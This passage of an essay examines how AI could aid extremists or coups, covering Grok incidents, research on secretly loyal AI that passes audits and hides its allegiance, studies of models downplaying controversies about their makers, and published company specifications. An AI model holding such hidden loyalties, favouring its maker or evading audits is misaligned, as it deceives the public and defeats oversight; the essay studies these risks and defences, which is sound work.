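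An incident two months earlier comes closer to deliberate interference. On 14 May 2025 someone altered Grok's prompt so that it would give a particular answer on a political topic, and Grok also cast doubt on the Holocaust around that time. Whatever the motive, one person with access to the prompt had apparently changed what a widely used AI told the public. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised to require review of any future prompt changes. In a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office published that July, members of Congress asked what checks the company had put in place.

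In the main Grok scandal of early 2026, users gave the chatbot photographs of real people, mostly women and girls, and it produced sexualised versions on request. xAI limited image generation to paying customers, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. This was a case of misuse and involved no ideology, since a model can produce such images without contempt for women, just by doing what users ask.

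### Seizing power with AI

A chatbot can spread hatred, but Hitler was able to kill millions because he controlled a state. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take control of a country, even an established democracy.

Their argument starts from the fact that coups have always needed a lot of people. Somebody has to drive the tanks and enough officials have to keep turning up for work, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants, a head of state could use machines that obeyed only him in place of anyone who might refuse.

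Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe a less open method, in which the head of an AI company builds secret loyalties into systems that others then buy and trust. Military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup on his behalf. Even without such loyalties, a few people inside a company or a government might have sole access to the most capable systems. They could use the systems' superhuman skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power step by step until nobody could stop them.

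The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the obstacles that other people used to provide. AI companies should write and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the companies more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If one supplier's robots turned out to be loyal to its chief executive, another supplier's robots could oppose them.

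Some of these safeguards also create risks. Sharing a model widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but lets more people misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think models whose weights anyone can download involve this trade-off, but they don't claim to know which effect would be larger.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), by Joe Kwon and colleagues, describes a secretly loyal AI as one that advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, the principal, without the knowledge of those who operate, audit or use it. The loyalty can be narrow, so that a specific cue triggers a specific act, or broad, so that the AI looks for opportunities everywhere and uses its own judgement about how to take them. Kwon's earlier post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the broad kind would be harder to catch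 because the attacker specifies only a goal and the AI works out what serves it in each new situation, so defenders have no fixed behaviour to look for. A commenter on the post adds that playing Hitler on cue is very different from reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf.

Researchers have built only narrow secret loyalties into AI models. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour a principal under certain conditions. Auditors who could study only the models' answers failed to distinguish these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. It is still unknown whether present methods could produce a broad loyalty.

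The research agenda also cites Grok 4, which in July 2025 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a political question. xAI said it had not intended this. Grok could identify xAI as its maker, and apparently inferred that it should find out what the company's owner thought. The case shows that a model can start treating one man's views as special without anyone training it to. It isn't a secret loyalty by Kwon's definition, which requires intent, and checking its owner's opinions is not yet scheming for him.

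Defenders have some advantages against a secret loyalty that they lack against an accidental goal. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* (2026) points out that an AI with an accidental goal could want almost anything, while only a limited number of people could plausibly have planted a loyalty to themselves. Auditors can list those people and test how the AI treats each one. The AI also has to recognise the person it is loyal to, so defenders could impersonate that person and watch what it does. The threat of prison may deter people from planting a loyalty, whereas it can't prevent accidents in training. But a human attacker can study the audits and keep adjusting the AI until it passes them.

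### Would an extremist have the chance?

The essay on secret loyalties argues that anyone planting a whole extremist ideology in a leading model is unlikely. Few people are both committed to a deeply unpopular creed and able to interfere with a major company's training, while many people with that access have ordinary selfish ambitions. An ideologue would also struggle to write down all his values, so he would do better to make the AI loyal to him and let it find out what he wanted.

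The point about numbers holds as long as extremists have to get in secretly. But they can also take power openly, as in the 1930s, when Hitler was appointed chancellor and his party gained the use of Germany's universities, army and state engineers. An extremist government could order a company to change a model's training, or build its own model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) ranks state actors and the leaders of AI companies as the most worrying people for much the same reason: they have access and are hard to check.

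According to the essay, it is somewhat reassuring that a loyal AI would inherit its principal's limits. A chief executive wants his family, friends and reputation to survive, so an AI that served him would not kill everyone, as a paperclip maximiser might. Even a fairly ruthless principal would rule out a lot. This is reassuring for humanity as a whole, but not for any group that an extremist principal wants to destroy. His wish to protect his own people might even give the AI a reason to attack that group first.

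A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* raises a different objection, that the danger from human plotters and the danger from AI are not separate. Plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could hardly ask other people to supervise. If those systems had hidden goals, the coup would give them their best opportunity to pursue them. The commenter is hopeful on one point. If the AI systems took a country and gave it to the person who had instructed them, we would at least have learned that alignment works.

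### Could he make a superintelligence share his values?

A bad actor who wants a superintelligence on his side must, like everyone else, solve the technical problem of giving it a particular goal and being confident that the goal will last. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can do this with current methods, and if they are right, a fanatic who tried would get something strange rather than loyal. The essay on secret loyalties concludes that the attacker and the defenders could both lose, because the attacker may hand power to AI systems that he believes are loyal but that have entirely different goals.

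Loyalty also raises questions that a simpler goal doesn't. The essay discusses whether a loyal AI should obey its principal's instructions or promote his values, and whether it should rely on his beliefs or its own. The answers could matter a great deal if the principal is an extremist who wants a minority dead because he believes it is poisoning the water. A superintelligence would know that this was false. It would kill them if it obeyed his orders, but it would refuse to kill anyone if it did what he would want knowing the facts, much as an extrapolating AI would hand Fred the box that actually held the diamond. Plenty of extremists would be furious if their own AI corrected them, so they have a reason to ask for plain obedience. A man like Goebbels, who kept his hatred after he stopped believing the forgery, would get the same result either way.

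Those who fear bad actors more reply that progress in alignment helps anyone who controls training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at the methods developers use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model toward whatever its evaluators prefer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, replaces most human ratings with a model's judgements based on a written list of principles. Representation engineering, a form of steering, can make a model less honest as easily as more honest. None of these methods works only for decent goals. The Anthropic researchers acknowledged that constitutional AI makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

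According to the same paper, a small amount of further training can undo the behaviour that such methods instil. This helps a bad actor who gets hold of a well-behaved model, but the values he trains into it may be just as easy to undo.

On the present evidence, both sides are partly right. Developers can already give a model a manner and a set of opinions, and Gab made its propagandist with little more than a page of instructions. Keeping a capable agent within bounds through a long task is much harder, as OpenAI found when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A would-be dictator needs an AI closer to that agent, which OpenAI could not yet rely on, than to a propagandist that only has to talk.

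A simple calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. Let q be the probability that whoever controls the training of a superintelligence gives it the goals they intend. Let b be the probability that this person is a bad actor, and d the probability that an AI with unintended goals would be disastrous. Assume that intended goals lead to disaster only when a bad actor chose them, and that they always do in that case. The risk from intended goals is then b × q, and the risk from unintended goals is d × (1 − q). The table uses purely illustrative values of b = 0.1 and d = 0.5.

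| Reliability of alignment (q) | Risk from a bad actor's goals | Risk from accidental goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

When alignment is unreliable, accidents make up almost all of the danger. As alignment improves, the bad actor's share grows, and with these numbers it exceeds the share from accidents once q passes about 0.83. The total danger still falls, because it equals d − (d − b) × q, which decreases as q rises whenever d is larger than b. But an optimist who thinks accidental goals would usually be harmless might put d at 0.05. That is smaller than b, so better alignment would increase the total danger. People who are relaxed about misaligned AI therefore have the most reason to worry about who controls it.

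The real quantities would not stay fixed. Better methods might attract more bad actors, which would raise b. Unreliable methods would probably not put them off, according to the essay on secret loyalties, since many attackers might accept a 90 per cent risk of losing control for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence. A fanatic who expects to lose anyway would have even less reason to hold back. Someone in a hurry to beat his enemies would probably take less care than a cautious company, so an attempt to build an extremist AI could easily end in an accident that harms everybody.

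Some measures reduce both kinds of risk without making an AI easier to steer toward harmful goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend slowing the race between companies and states, requiring outside experts to assess a system before its release, and making developers liable for harm.

### Whose values developers install

An AI aligned with all of humanity, or with every being whose interests matter, would in principle have nobody outside its concern to sacrifice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, but observe that in practice whoever has access to the training can replace that target with another. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, describes the technology itself as neutral and locates the risks in its application. That may be true of a training algorithm, but not of a finished assistant, which someone has trained to help with some requests and refuse others.

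Some companies publish the behaviour they aim for. The constitution that Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026 includes a short list of things Claude should never do, whoever asks and however good the argument seems. These include helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or political control, and helping to kill or disempower most of humanity. In less extreme cases, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether power is being won by means widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether those seeking it are acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a tyrant has always needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic itself asks for help.

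This is close to what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar asked for, since it would restore the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec mainly rules out certain uses. In it, OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models for genocide, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or to undermine human autonomy and participation in civic life. It also forbids the assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", which would exclude most secret loyalties if the training worked.

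An AI may not behave as its published specification requires. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies specifically about their own creators. The paper compares this with promises from several companies, including Anthropic's statement that it does not want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. Playing down a scandal is much less serious than assisting a coup, but it is a bias toward the maker that the public would not learn about from a published specification.

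Legitimacy is also hard to judge, as the British government found when it tried to define extremism. People who overthrow a dictator break his laws, and a government that cancels an election may have a court's approval. A model that refused to help with anything irregular would be useless to the dictator's opponents, while one that relied on its own view of who deserved power would be making a political decision it had no mandate to make. Anthropic's firmest rules avoid part of this difficulty because they only limit Claude's own actions. Claude can always comply by refusing, and the rules don't require it to stop coups.

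These rules bind only the companies that adopt them, and a movement that trains its own model will leave them out. Anthropic also says that its constitution covers its general-purpose models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Theft is a harder problem. Under the constitution, if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive, but not deceive the thief, sabotage his work or resist retraining. Anthropic chose this because a model willing to resist a thief might also resist its own developers after wrongly concluding that they were the villains. As a result, a thief with enough skill could train the refusals out of Claude without Claude resisting.
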